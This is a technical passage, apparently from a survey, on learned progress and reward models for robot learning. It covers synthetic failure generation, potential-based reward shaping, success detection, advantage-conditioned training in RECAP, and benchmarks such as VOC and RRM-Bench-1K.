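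The label still can't fall when the robot loses progress, because it adds up amounts of visible change, which are never negative. When the gripper lets go of the cube's corner and backs away, the image changes a lot, and the label rises. That rise can't exceed the grasp's share of the total, but the retry increases that share from 0.19 to about 0.28 because the grasp now takes six seconds instead of two.

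## Supplying failures without human labels

Most robot recordings are demonstrations, because people made them for imitation learning. When the label is elapsed time, the score only rises during a successful demonstration, so a model trained only on demonstrations never learns when the score should fall. RoboReward took much of its data from Open X-Embodiment, a shared collection of about a million robot demonstrations, and every recording it used from that collection was a success.

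Tests on successful recordings don't expose the problem. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, trained one version of their model only to predict progress. On successful recordings from unfamiliar settings, its scores had a correlation of 0.93 with time, almost the same as the full model's 0.94. The two versions differed much more on a second test, which checked whether their final scores put failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task in the right order. The measure was Kendall's τ:

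$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Three attempts make three pairs, so putting one pair in the wrong order gives a score of (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The progress-only version scored 0.31, and the full model scored 0.64. If there were no ties, the progress-only version put about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, and the full model about a sixth.

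The full model's training included failures. Real failures are expensive to collect, and a failed attempt has no simple progress curve to use as a label. Many of the failures that reward models learn from are therefore synthetic, made by editing recordings, altering instructions or disturbing simulations.

### Playing recordings backward

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, make failures by rewinding successful videos. Their software picks a random frame *i*, keeps the video up to that point, and then adds the previous *k* frames in reverse order. The model *R* takes the video so far and the instruction *z*, and training minimizes its squared error on both parts:

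$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rewind}} = \sum_{t=1}^{i}\Big(R(o_{1:t},z)-\frac{t}{T}\Big)^2+\sum_{t=1}^{k}\Big(R([o_{1:i},\,o_{i-1:i-t}],z)-\frac{i-t}{T}\Big)^2$$

Suppose the software samples the 20-second cube recording once per second and rewinds four frames from second 10. The target rises to 0.50, then falls to 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. On screen, the gripper carries the cube halfway to the bowl, then puts it back where it started and lets go.

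A real drop looks quite different from a rewound video. If the cube slips at second 12 from a height of 20 cm, it reaches the table in about 0.2 seconds, while the arm keeps moving toward the bowl. In the rewound video, the arm and cube go back together. A model could learn from such videos that a retreating arm means lost progress, a cue that is missing from a real slip. Rewinding comes closer to a real failure at the moment of the grasp, where a few reversed frames look like a gripper that closed on the cube and lost it.

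Some rewound videos are physically impossible, such as water rising from a cup into a jug. Zhang, Luo and colleagues argue that these videos shouldn't affect reinforcement learning because the robot will never produce them. That may be true, but the model still lacks examples of how the robot will fail.

ReWiND also trains on mismatched pairs, which combine an instruction with a video of an unrelated task and have a target progress of 0 throughout. Without these pairs, a model could ignore the instruction and still predict progress well.

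People steered the robot through about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 tasks, and Open X-Embodiment supplied roughly 356,000 more recordings. A new task needs a description but no demonstrations, though in the experiments a person also signaled success while the policy practiced. Detecting success with a score threshold didn't work because the range of scores varied between new tasks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report that ReWiND did twice as well as competing methods in simulation and made pre-trained policies on a real two-armed robot five times better. Both results are for the complete system, including the extra data, so they don't measure the effect of rewinding alone.

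World Value Models repeats some frames so that the network learns from pauses, and it reverses others. A clip made from the cube recording might run normally to second 10, hold that frame for three seconds, play backward to second 8 and then continue forward. The correct score would rise, stay level, fall and rise again. But every image still comes from a successful recording, so no clip can show the cube lying beside the bowl. The edits require no human labels, but someone must first have selected the successful recordings.

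### Changing the instruction or the ending

Lee and colleagues create failures for RoboReward by pairing videos of successes with different instructions, without altering any images. For example, a video of a robot putting the red cube in the bowl shows a failure if the instruction is to put the blue cube there.

GPT-5 mini describes the scene and the robot's actions in a successful recording, using one frame per second. It then plans alternative commands that the same video would satisfy to different degrees. A smaller language model writes one command for each failing grade, and GPT-5 mini checks the commands. If they are inconsistent as a set, the software generates a new set.

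The software also cuts videos short at early, middle and late points while keeping the original instruction. GPT-5 mini checks these clips too, because a late cut may come after the task is complete. For example, cutting the cube recording at second 17 would remove only part of the retreat.

The grades depend on the final state. The cube examples below are illustrations.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
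| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No relevant change | Full video, "Put the blue cube in the bowl" |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change | Video cut at second 10, original instruction |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements missed | Full video, "Put the red cube on the plate" |
| 4 | Right place and intent, one minor requirement missed | Full video, "Put the red cube in the bowl, touching the rim" |
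| 5 | Everything satisfied | Full video, original instruction |

Two rules in the instructions for GPT-5 mini's check conflict. One gives a grade of 1 when the robot handles the wrong object. The other requires GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the main object in the command doesn't match the one in the video. Applied literally, the second rule would discard the "blue cube" example along with the rest of the training data on wrong-object failures. This may help explain why Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues later found that RoboReward often gave its top grade to a robot that had picked up the wrong object.

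The training set contains 45,072 examples. Of these, 7,337 come from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests that people scored from 0 to 100. Lee and colleagues converted those scores to the five grades. The other examples needed no new human labels but relied on the assumption that every original demonstration had succeeded. Lee and colleagues trained the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL on the full set to give each video one grade.

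They then tested 22 VLMs, all released by the end of 2025, on 2,831 videos whose task descriptions didn't appear in the training data. They scored each model by its mean absolute error in grades. If all five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | All test data | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
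| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before training | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |

GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model had already approved the grades of the generated examples. A person also checked every test example, but saw the proposed grade and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting it, which could have influenced the decision. Examples the person rejected were left out of the test.

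RoboArena is a better guide to performance on real failures because its grades began as human scores of actual attempts. Training lowered the 8B model's error by only 0.079 on RoboArena, compared with 0.234 on the Open X-Embodiment data.

Removing the synthetic failures shows the same pattern. Without any of them, the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 overall but barely changed on RoboArena, going from 0.806 to 0.797. Removing only the shortened videos gave 1.075 overall and 0.813 on RoboArena. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, covers too few situations to train a general model. That seems right, but some of the improvement may come from learning what the process for generating synthetic failures produces, because the same process generated the failures in the rest of the test.

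Accuracy also varied widely between sources. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one set of picking and stacking tasks but 1.491 on a set where the robot pushed objects into position. RoboReward 8B's error reached 1.394 on a two-armed towel task. Some mistakes would be obvious to a person. For example, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left a drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. In a real-robot experiment, policies trained on RoboReward 8B's grades did better than those trained on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5's, but worse than those trained on a person's rewards.

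### Comparing whole attempts

Grading an attempt only at its end avoids having to decide how far it had progressed at each moment. Robometer gives a progress score at every frame, but it learns from failures by comparing them with better attempts. If the cube slips at second 12 in one recording and another recording shows a success, the label only has to identify the second attempt as better, so nobody has to decide whether the first should score 0.3 or 0.2 at second 15.

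Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B. During training it takes an instruction and two videos, and it has three outputs: progress at each frame of the first video, whether the task is complete at each frame of that video, and which video shows the better attempt. The total loss adds the errors on all three:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}$$

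The preference loss is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gives to the better video. The progress loss uses elapsed time as its target. The software samples eight frames from each video so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

The pairs come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task with different results. The more successful one is better.
- Videos of two different tasks. The software keeps one instruction at random, and the video that doesn't match it gets a progress target of 0. Half of these pairs come from the same dataset, so the model can't always rely on differences between laboratories.
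- A successful video and a partly or fully reversed copy. The original is better, and the targets fall during the reversed part.

In use, Robometer needs only one video.

Its training collection, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 recordings from 21 types of robot and from people. About 140,000 of them, or 13%, come from datasets assembled to include both successes and failures. Simulators produced nearly three-quarters of those, so real failures make up a small part of RBM-1M.

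Robometer needed no new human comparisons, but many of its labels still came from people. RoboArena's human scores determine which of two attempts is better. Other datasets already included success flags, some of which did not come from people. In SOAR, a set of recordings from a robot practicing on its own, a VLM had flagged the attempts, and many had a wrong flag or an impossible task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used another VLM to filter the set, which removed 45% of it.

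They also watched ten recordings from each source and marked when the task was complete. Operators often moved the arm back to its starting position before they stopped recording, so elapsed time put the end too late. They used the marks to set a single cutoff for each source, which corrects this for all its recordings. For the cube recording, a cutoff of 80% would place the end of the task at second 16, when the cube is in the bowl. Marking a source takes about two minutes, but it is still human labeling under the strict definition. If the end varied too much between a source's recordings, they used that source only for comparisons.

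Comparisons helped even without failed recordings. On the unfamiliar settings, adding comparisons to the progress-only version raised τ from 0.31 to 0.54, and adding failed recordings raised it to 0.64. The average gap between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.24 and then to 0.32. Most of the improvement therefore came from mismatched tasks and rewound successes, which can be generated from demonstrations.

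Failed recordings made a bigger difference in a smaller experiment on LIBERO. The progress-only version trained on 1,709 successful demonstrations and had a τ of 0.63 on new tasks. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.74, and adding 1,929 failed attempts raised it to 0.92. To make the failures, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues replayed demonstrations with random noise added to each action, which produces less varied mistakes than a robot really makes. The training failures probably helped so much because the test failures were made the same way.

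The model did better when it processed both videos together, with a τ of 0.64, than when it scored each video separately and learned from the Bradley–Terry formula, with a τ of 0.33. Replacing the VLM with a larger version of ReWiND's network lowered τ to 0.01, but that network was designed for small datasets, so this result doesn't show that rewinding is ineffective.

To separate the training method from the amount of data, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also trained Robometer on RoboReward's data alone:

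| Model | Training data | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TOPReward | No robot-specific training | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | About 100,000 recordings | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | RoboReward's 45,000 examples | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | RoboReward's 45,000 examples | 0.50 |
| Robometer 4B | RoboReward's 45,000 examples | 0.55 |
| Robometer 4B | RBM-1M | 0.64 |

The method accounts for a gain of 0.05 over RoboReward 4B, and the larger collection adds another 0.09. Robo-Dopamine was at a disadvantage because it normally uses a picture of the goal, which the test didn't provide. *ROBOMETER* gives the size of the test set as 976 recordings in one place and 571 in another.

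*RoboValue* (2026), a later benchmark, also ranks Robometer above both RoboReward models on all 14 tasks in one comparison. Some of that gap may arise because RoboReward outputs only five grades and learned to judge a video by its final state.

Robometer can also learn about new kinds of failure from a modest amount of extra data. Further training on about 11,000 recordings from RoboFAC, a dataset of failures and corrections, raised its τ on that dataset from 0.44 to 0.80. The original VLM reached only 0.10 after the same training, even though its scores on successful videos had a correlation of 0.73 with time.

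Because Robometer uses only video, it may not detect a failed grasp until its effects are visible. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also expect it to misjudge rare failures, and they recommend collecting real ones more systematically.

### Simulating failures and recoveries

*DenseReward* uses a simulator to produce physical mistakes, such as a falling cube, that are missing from edited recordings of successes. For each attempt, software places the objects at random, proposes up to 50 grasps and plans a path. It then carries out the task normally or introduces a specific fault.

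| Result | How the software produces it | Target score | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | No disturbance | Rises to the end | 2,303 |
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then falls | 2,511 |
| Missed grasp | Moves the grasp target away from the object | Rises until the miss, then falls | 2,603 |
| Dropped object | Adds random rotations during the carry | Rises until the drop, then falls | 2,295 |
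| Jitter | Adds small random movements to the joints | Rises, but on a lower scale | 2,514 |
| Recovery | Plans a new path after a collision | Falls, then rises to completion | 255 |

The simulator records exactly when the gripper touches the object and when the object leaves the table, so the software can find the stage boundaries without a VLM. The software also checks that the intended failure happened. For example, a shifted grasp sometimes still catches the object, and the software discards that attempt so the model doesn't train on a successful grasp labeled as a miss.

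These recordings show the arm and object separating, which a rewound recording of a successful carry can't show. Recoveries make up only 2% of the simulated attempts, and all of them follow a collision, so the model's training data contains few examples of a robot dropping an object and picking it up again.

The targets mix progress with the quality of the movement. After the cube lands on the table, the target keeps falling, even though the amount of work left stays the same until the robot acts. A jittery attempt gets a lower score even if the cube ends up in the bowl. These choices may still make a useful reward.

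DenseReward adds other simulated attempts and 2,986 real recordings from DROID, for a total of 26,579. People wrote the simulation code and the scoring rules, but nobody scored the simulated attempts individually. The paper doesn't explain how the DROID recordings got their scores.

The DenseReward model starts from Qwen3-VL-4B and takes the current image and two earlier ones as input. Its mean absolute error on the test data was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for RoboReward 8B and 0.366 for Robometer. The comparison favors DenseReward because the reference scores follow its own scoring rules. Qwen3-VL-4B without fine-tuning had an error of 0.289, lower than Robometer's, which suggests that the error partly measures disagreement over what a score should mean.

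Training without failures raised DenseReward's error from 0.081 to 0.131. The model's error was 0.259 on real recordings from DROID, compared with 0.044 to 0.081 on the three simulated sources. DROID made up about a ninth of the data, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the difference between simulation and reality.

One experiment used DenseReward's scores to steer a simulated arm directly. At each of 15 steps, the software tried 28 small actions, scored the resulting images and carried out the action with the highest score. DenseReward guided the arm better than the alternatives did, but not well enough to reach the object. The gripper's closest distance to the object averaged 0.229, compared with 0.267 using RoboReward 4B. If those distances are in meters, like the arm's 0.05-meter moves, the gripper typically stayed more than 20 cm away.

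It was more useful when combined with a reward for finishing the task. On a real arm, adding its scores to that reward raised successes from 6 to 8 out of 10 for stacking cups and from 4 to 7 out of 10 for putting a ball in a basket. The policies had only about 20 practice attempts for the cups and 10 for the ball, and with ten trials per task, either difference could be due to chance.

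## Turning progress scores into a training signal

Software has to convert progress scores into a reward for each step. Depending on the conversion, the same scores can train a robot to finish its task or to delay finishing it.

### Paying the level or the change

The simplest conversion uses the score itself as the reward. Suppose the robot is holding the cube above the bowl, where the score is 0.8, and the episode ends as soon as the cube is in the bowl. Releasing the cube at once earns 1.0, while hovering for 100 steps earns 100 × 0.8 = 80, so training favors hovering. Discounting narrows the gap, but with γ = 0.95 per step, hovering still earns about 16. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pixels* that a pick-and-place robot may learn to hover near its target in this way.

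Much of the problem comes from ending the episode at success. If every episode lasted 100 steps, a robot that released the cube immediately would keep receiving 1.0 per step, for a total of about 100. Using the progress score itself as the reward at each step also suits tasks in which the robot has to hold a state, such as the humanoid poses in the VLM-RM experiments.

Subtracting 1 from every score penalizes the robot for waiting, but it also gives the robot a reason to end the episode in any way it can. If knocking the bowl off the table ended the episode, the robot would avoid all further penalties by doing so. The reward in *π*0.6* is −1 per step, so it needs its large penalty for failure.

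Paying the change avoids both problems. The reward is the new score minus the previous one, so hovering earns nothing and releasing earns 0.2.

| Behavior, starting above the bowl | Score as reward | Score minus 1 | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release at once | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hover for 100 steps | 80 | −20 | 0 |
| Hover for 100 steps, then release | 81 | −20 | 0.2 |

### Potential-based shaping

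Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add rewards to a task without changing which policy is best. The task already has a true reward *R*, such as 1 for a cube in the bowl. To this they add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *s* is the state before an action and *s′* the state after it. The potential Φ is a fixed function that gives every state a number, and a progress score can serve as one.

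Over an attempt of *T* steps, the discounted sum of these added rewards is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Over n steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), because all the potentials in between cancel. If the task continues indefinitely, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the robot started, so every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

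Without the factor γ in the shaping formula, the robot can gain reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping the cube. Suppose a grasp raises the score from 0.3 to 0.5, the robot drops the cube a second later, and future rewards are discounted by γ = 0.95 per second. If the reward is the plain change in score, the robot gains 0.2 and then loses 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, for a net gain of 0.01. With the shaping formula, the total over the same two seconds is −0.029, the same as for leaving the cube on the table. Robo-Dopamine's success rate fell sharply when plain changes replaced potential-based shaping, though such a small gain may not explain the whole decline.

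Episodes that end need one more rule, because the remaining term γᵀΦ(s_T) then depends on where the robot stopped. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual solution, which he credits to Grześ (2017): set the potential to 0 at the end of every episode. Without discounting, the cube task then looks like this:

| Event | Potential afterwards | Added reward | True reward | Total |
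| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot reaches the cube | 0.3 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Robot grasps it | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Robot carries it to the bowl | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Robot releases it; episode ends | 0 | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

The total is 1, the same as with the true reward alone, but the robot receives most of it earlier. A robot still hovering when time runs out loses its 0.8 and ends with 0.

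Without that rule, a hovering robot would keep the 0.8. Suppose a release succeeds only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the cube on the table, where the potential is 0.3. Releasing would earn an average of 0.1 × (1 + 1) + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.47. The robot would do better to hover for 0.8, even though only a release can complete the task. With the rule, releasing earns an average of 0.1 and hovering earns 0.

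*ELLA* (2021), which rewards completed sub-tasks, uses a similar correction. It subtracts the sub-task rewards at the last step of a successful attempt, so the attempt has the same return as it would without them. It also keeps those rewards small enough that a failed attempt never has a higher return than an attempt by the best policy.

### What the theorem guarantees

By the theorem, *R* + *F* and *R* have the same optimal policies. According to Bahrpeyma, potential differences are the only added rewards of this general kind that preserve the optimal policies in every environment, apart from trivial rescaling. Other forms can preserve them in environments with the right structure.

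The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly a policy learns. Bahrpeyma describes Wiewiora's proof that, for a simple algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, shaping has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ instead of 0. A good potential therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it because the algorithm has to correct the estimates. This fits the simulated door-opening experiment in which a potential learned from mostly wrong labels slowed early training. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the benefit also depends on the initial value estimates and the size of the true reward, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase the benefit.

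When the progress score is the only reward, the theorem provides no useful guarantee. With *R* = 0 everywhere, every policy earns 0, so all policies are equally good, and the theorem guarantees only that they remain so after shaping. If the final potential is 0, every attempt from the same start earns a total of −Φ(s₀), so the returns can't be used to tell good attempts from bad ones.

A system can get a useful reward from the score alone by leaving the final potential in place. The return is then γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so training pushes the policy toward whatever ending gets the highest score. If a cube behind the bowl appears on camera to be inside it and gets a score of 1.0, leaving the cube there earns as much reward as success. Telescoping prevents the policy from gaining reward by looping, but it doesn't correct a wrong final score.

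When a VLM supplies the success signal, shaping likewise preserves the policy that is best under that signal, even where the VLM is wrong.

### When changes fail to cancel

Telescoping depends on each moment having a single score. A pairwise model doesn't provide one, because it takes two images and estimates the change between them. Suppose it gives +0.2 when the gripper grasps the cube but 0 when the cube falls back to the table. A robot that drops and regrasps the cube fifty times then earns 50 × 0.2 = 10, while completing the whole task earns 1.

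Missing a drop in progress is a realistic error. Liang and colleagues found that the 3-billion-parameter version of Robo-Dopamine's model detected fewer than half of the drops in their benchmark. Bahrpeyma describes a similar fault in a 1998 experiment, long before VLMs. An agent riding a simulated bicycle received extra reward for progress toward a goal and learned to ride in circles collecting it.

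To avoid this when there is no discounting, the added rewards around any closed loop of states must sum to zero, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Training a model on image pairs in both orders, as TimeRewarder does, helps with loops of two states, but longer loops can still produce a net reward. For example, a model could give +0.2 from A to B, +0.2 from B to C and −0.3 from C back to A. Even if reversing any of these steps exactly reverses the sign of its reward, each trip around the loop adds 0.1. Liang and colleagues include such cycles among the tests that a pairwise model should pass.

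Robo-Dopamine's hops limit the gain from repeated grasps because each hop covers a share of the remaining distance. The correct hop for grasping the cube is (0.5 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.29. If the model fails to detect each drop, the running total stays at 0.5 after the first drop, then rises to 0.64 with the next grasp and 0.74 with the one after. After ten of these extra grasps it reaches 0.98. The robot can't earn 10 this way, but it can get a nearly full score without moving the cube to the bowl. Robo-Dopamine also compares the current state directly with the start and goal images, which helps correct the estimate.

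Another solution is to compare every image with the same reference, such as the first frame, and use the result as the score for that moment. It is also possible to reward only progress beyond the best score so far. A robot that drops the cube and picks it up again fifty times then gets no extra reward, but it isn't penalized for the drops either.

Retraining the scorer during practice can also break the cancellation. Suppose the old model scored the grasped cube at 0.5 and the new one scores it at 0.6. If the robot gains 0.6 for grasping the cube but later loses only 0.5 for dropping it, it keeps 0.1. Bahrpeyma explains that a changing potential is still safe in principle if the same number is added on reaching a state and subtracted on leaving it. For stored attempts, the simplest precaution is to rescore both frames of every step with the same model.

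### Detecting success and ending the attempt

On a real robot, either a person or a model has to decide when the task is finished. The simplest automatic test is a threshold on the progress score, but this failed for ReWiND because the range of scores varied between tasks. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer's success output to be 0 for every frame before the end of a task and 1 at the end. They gave extra weight to the finished frames, which are rare.

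Some systems use one progress estimate both to reward the robot and to judge when the task is done. Liang and colleagues' survey describes two of them. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* predicts the number of steps left, uses a fall in that number as the reward, and counts a low enough number as success. In EVOLVE-VLA, a model adds up changes measured against milestone frames, and the total is used both to reward the attempt and to end it.

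False alarms do more harm here than in ordinary scoring. If the detector reports success while the cube is still above the bowl, the robot earns the final reward and the episode stops before any image can show the mistake. Training then teaches the robot to stop there. If the detector misses a success, the robot keeps moving after the task is done and may knock the cube out again.

Checking for success more often makes it more likely that an attempt ends too early. Suppose a detector wrongly reports success on 1% of unfinished frames, and these errors are independent. With one check per second, 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of 16-second attempts end too early. With ten checks per second, about 80% do. Requiring three positive results in a row would nearly eliminate these early endings if the errors were in fact independent. In practice, neighboring frames look alike, so the detector may make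 the same mistake on all three.

### Smoothing and scoring delay

Xu and colleagues point out that general-purpose VLMs are not trained to produce scores that vary smoothly over time. In the earlier cube example, the change in score from one second to the next had a random error of about 0.07, larger than the true change. Averaging the last five scores before taking the difference cuts that error to about 0.014.

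Averaging delays changes in the score. If the cube falls and its score drops by 0.4, the average takes five seconds to register the whole loss, at 0.08 per second. The robot is therefore partly penalized for the actions it takes to pick the cube up again. The median of the last three scores is better at removing a single outlier, and it delays a real drop by only one frame.

Ignoring small changes is riskier because gains and losses no longer cancel. If the software discards every change smaller than 0.05, a robot could lose progress in steps of 0.04 without penalty, then regain it in one quick movement and collect the reward.

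Computing a score also takes time. The progress model that Wu, Yuan and colleagues trained needs about 0.36 seconds, during which a robot that acts ten times per second takes three or four more actions. This delay doesn't harm training if the software attaches each score to the frame it describes and waits for the score before updating the policy. If the software attached the score to the robot's latest action instead, it might give lifting the cube the reward for grasping it. The delay does matter for success detection, because the robot keeps moving until the result arrives. With their much slower contrast model, the robot would have finished its four-second retreat by then.

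### Practice, fixed recordings and filtering

In online training, the robot practices with the current policy, a model scores the new attempts, and the algorithm updates the policy before the next attempts. The policy can discover behavior that no demonstration contains, but it can also learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, as later experiments show. The scorer has to work from the frames recorded so far, and Robometer does this by computing each frame's score only from that frame and earlier ones.

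Offline training uses a fixed set of recordings, so the policy can't collect more of the behavior that the scorer overrates, although the scorer's mistakes can still mislead the policy. The scorer can also use the whole recording, which GVL and TOPReward's rescaled scores require.

Filtering requires the least from a scorer, which only has to separate good attempts from bad ones. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts succeeded, and the scorer accepts 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. It keeps 27 successes and 7 failures, so the share of successes rises from 30% to 79%. The policy then learns to imitate the selected attempts, without using their scores. Filtering can't help if none of the attempts succeeded, and it discards any useful parts of the failures. To save those parts, VLAC-Cut, a method in Liang and colleagues' survey, cuts each attempt into segments and keeps or discards each one.

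### Advantage-conditioned training in RECAP

RECAP, the training method in *π*0.6*, keeps the failures and tells the policy which actions were good. It has three steps, which the team can repeat:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt as a success or failure. An expert may take over to correct a mistake.
2. A value model, which starts from a small VLM, learns to predict the return from each moment. For a successful attempt, this is minus the number of steps left.
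3. The value model rates the actions in the recordings, and the policy trains on all of them with the ratings as an extra input.

The rating depends on the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value model predicted. Over *N* steps it is

$$A_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where *V* is the predicted value and $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step *t*. Suppose the model predicts 100 steps to go as the gripper approaches the cube, so *V* = −100. Twenty steps later, after a clean grasp, it predicts 70. The advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = +10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If the cube had slipped and the prediction had risen to 130, the advantage would be −50. Hovering for those 20 steps would give −20. For a single step, the formula is the true reward plus a potential-based term without discounting, with *V*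 as the potential.

If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the policy's text input includes "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy is trained by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action given the images, the instruction and this label. When the robot is deployed, the label is always positive, so the policy produces the kind of action associated with good results in training. The label is sometimes omitted during training so that the policy can also act without one.

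Using only two labels limits the effect of noisy value estimates. A false jump in the estimate can turn a negative label positive, but a huge jump has no more influence than a small one that flips the label, whereas in weighted imitation a large error can multiply an action's weight. The drawback is that two labels don't distinguish a slightly helpful action from a decisive one.

The *π*0.6* team compared RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates actions with higher advantages more strongly, and a version of PPO, using the same data to train each method to fold T-shirts and shorts. RECAP completed by far the most folds per hour. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower policy, while PPO needed very small updates to remain stable and still performed poorly. The comparison slightly favored the other two methods, because some of the data came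 from policies that RECAP had already improved.

Adding practice data roughly halved the failure rate on two difficult tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, and more than doubled how many times the robot completed each task per hour. In a narrower test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, it succeeded 97% of the time under a strict standard.

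RECAP trains on one batch of recordings at a time, and *ExToken* (2026) classifies it as offline reinforcement learning. The improved policy collects the next batch, so it can still encounter situations that the value model misjudges. New success labels from people then help correct the model.

RECAP depends on human labels and other human work. Pre-training used tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations, and each new task starts with more. People reset the scene between practice attempts and judge every attempt on several measures of quality, which the team combines into a success label. When an expert takes over, RECAP labels all of the expert's actions positive, whatever the value model predicts, on the assumption that experts always make good corrections.

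A VLM could supply the success labels instead, but each wrong label would distort the values learned for a whole attempt. If the VLM marked a failed attempt as a success, the value model would learn to assign the final frame 0, the highest possible value, and to rate the frames just before it as only a few steps from completion.

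## How closely the scores follow the task

Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that a policy's improvement after training on generated reward scores doesn't by itself show that the scores follow progress faithfully. The learning algorithm or a strong starting policy may explain the gain. Researchers therefore also test scores directly on recordings. One popular test needs no labels because it compares the scores with elapsed time.

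### Correlation with time

Value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma and colleagues introduced along with GVL, is the rank correlation between a recording's scores and the order of its frames in time. If no two scores are equal, the usual formula is

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of frames and $d_i$ is the difference between frame *i*'s place in time and its place by score. A VOC of 1 means that the score rises at every frame, and −1 means that it falls at every frame.

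This makes sense for an expert demonstration, in which progress should rise steadily. It doesn't make sense once the robot loses progress. Suppose the cube slips just after second 12 and the gripper is back at the cube by second 16:

| Second | Correct score | Place in time | Place by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 5 | 3 |

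The squared differences add up to 6, so the VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A scorer that scores all five moments correctly gets 0.7, while one that ignores the images and counts seconds gets 1.

Ma and colleagues expected failed attempts to have a low VOC, and used this to detect success. On simulated two-armed tasks, they counted an attempt as successful if its VOC was above 0.5. This was correct 71% of the time, or 75% with one example in the prompt. The method worked only when GVL shuffled the frames, because successes and failures otherwise had similar VOCs.

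Most reported VOC figures come from successful recordings alone. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026), for instance, leaves failures and recoveries out of its VOC and separately measures whether the score drops and rebounds around a retry. A high VOC on successes doesn't show whether a score follows the task or only elapsed time. RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark by Liang and colleagues, includes a control that reads only elapsed time. The control's VOC was 1.000, higher than that of any real evaluator, yet it never reported a loss of progress and gave every attempt the same final score.

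### How RRM-Bench-1K works

RRM-Bench-1K contains 1,117 videos of real robots, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. The robots are of five types, three with a single arm and two with a pair. Each camera view of an attempt counts as a separate video, and so does each version with a narrower instruction. The published counts imply fewer than 220 separate attempts.

For each task, people specified what the instruction requires and when the robot should lose credit. A book placed on a shelf stops counting if it falls off, but a required action such as pressing a button still counts after the robot moves away. Annotators then checked the events that a model had proposed for each attempt and marked any it had missed. Software turned the events into a reference score over time.

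Four suites of videos separate the task from cues that usually accompany success:

| Suite | What could mislead a scorer | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action–Effect | The motion looks right but has no effect | Wiping with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | The robot uses the wrong object, place or order | Releasing a product into the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | The robot achieves something and then undoes it | Knocking over a shelf that holds the books it put there |
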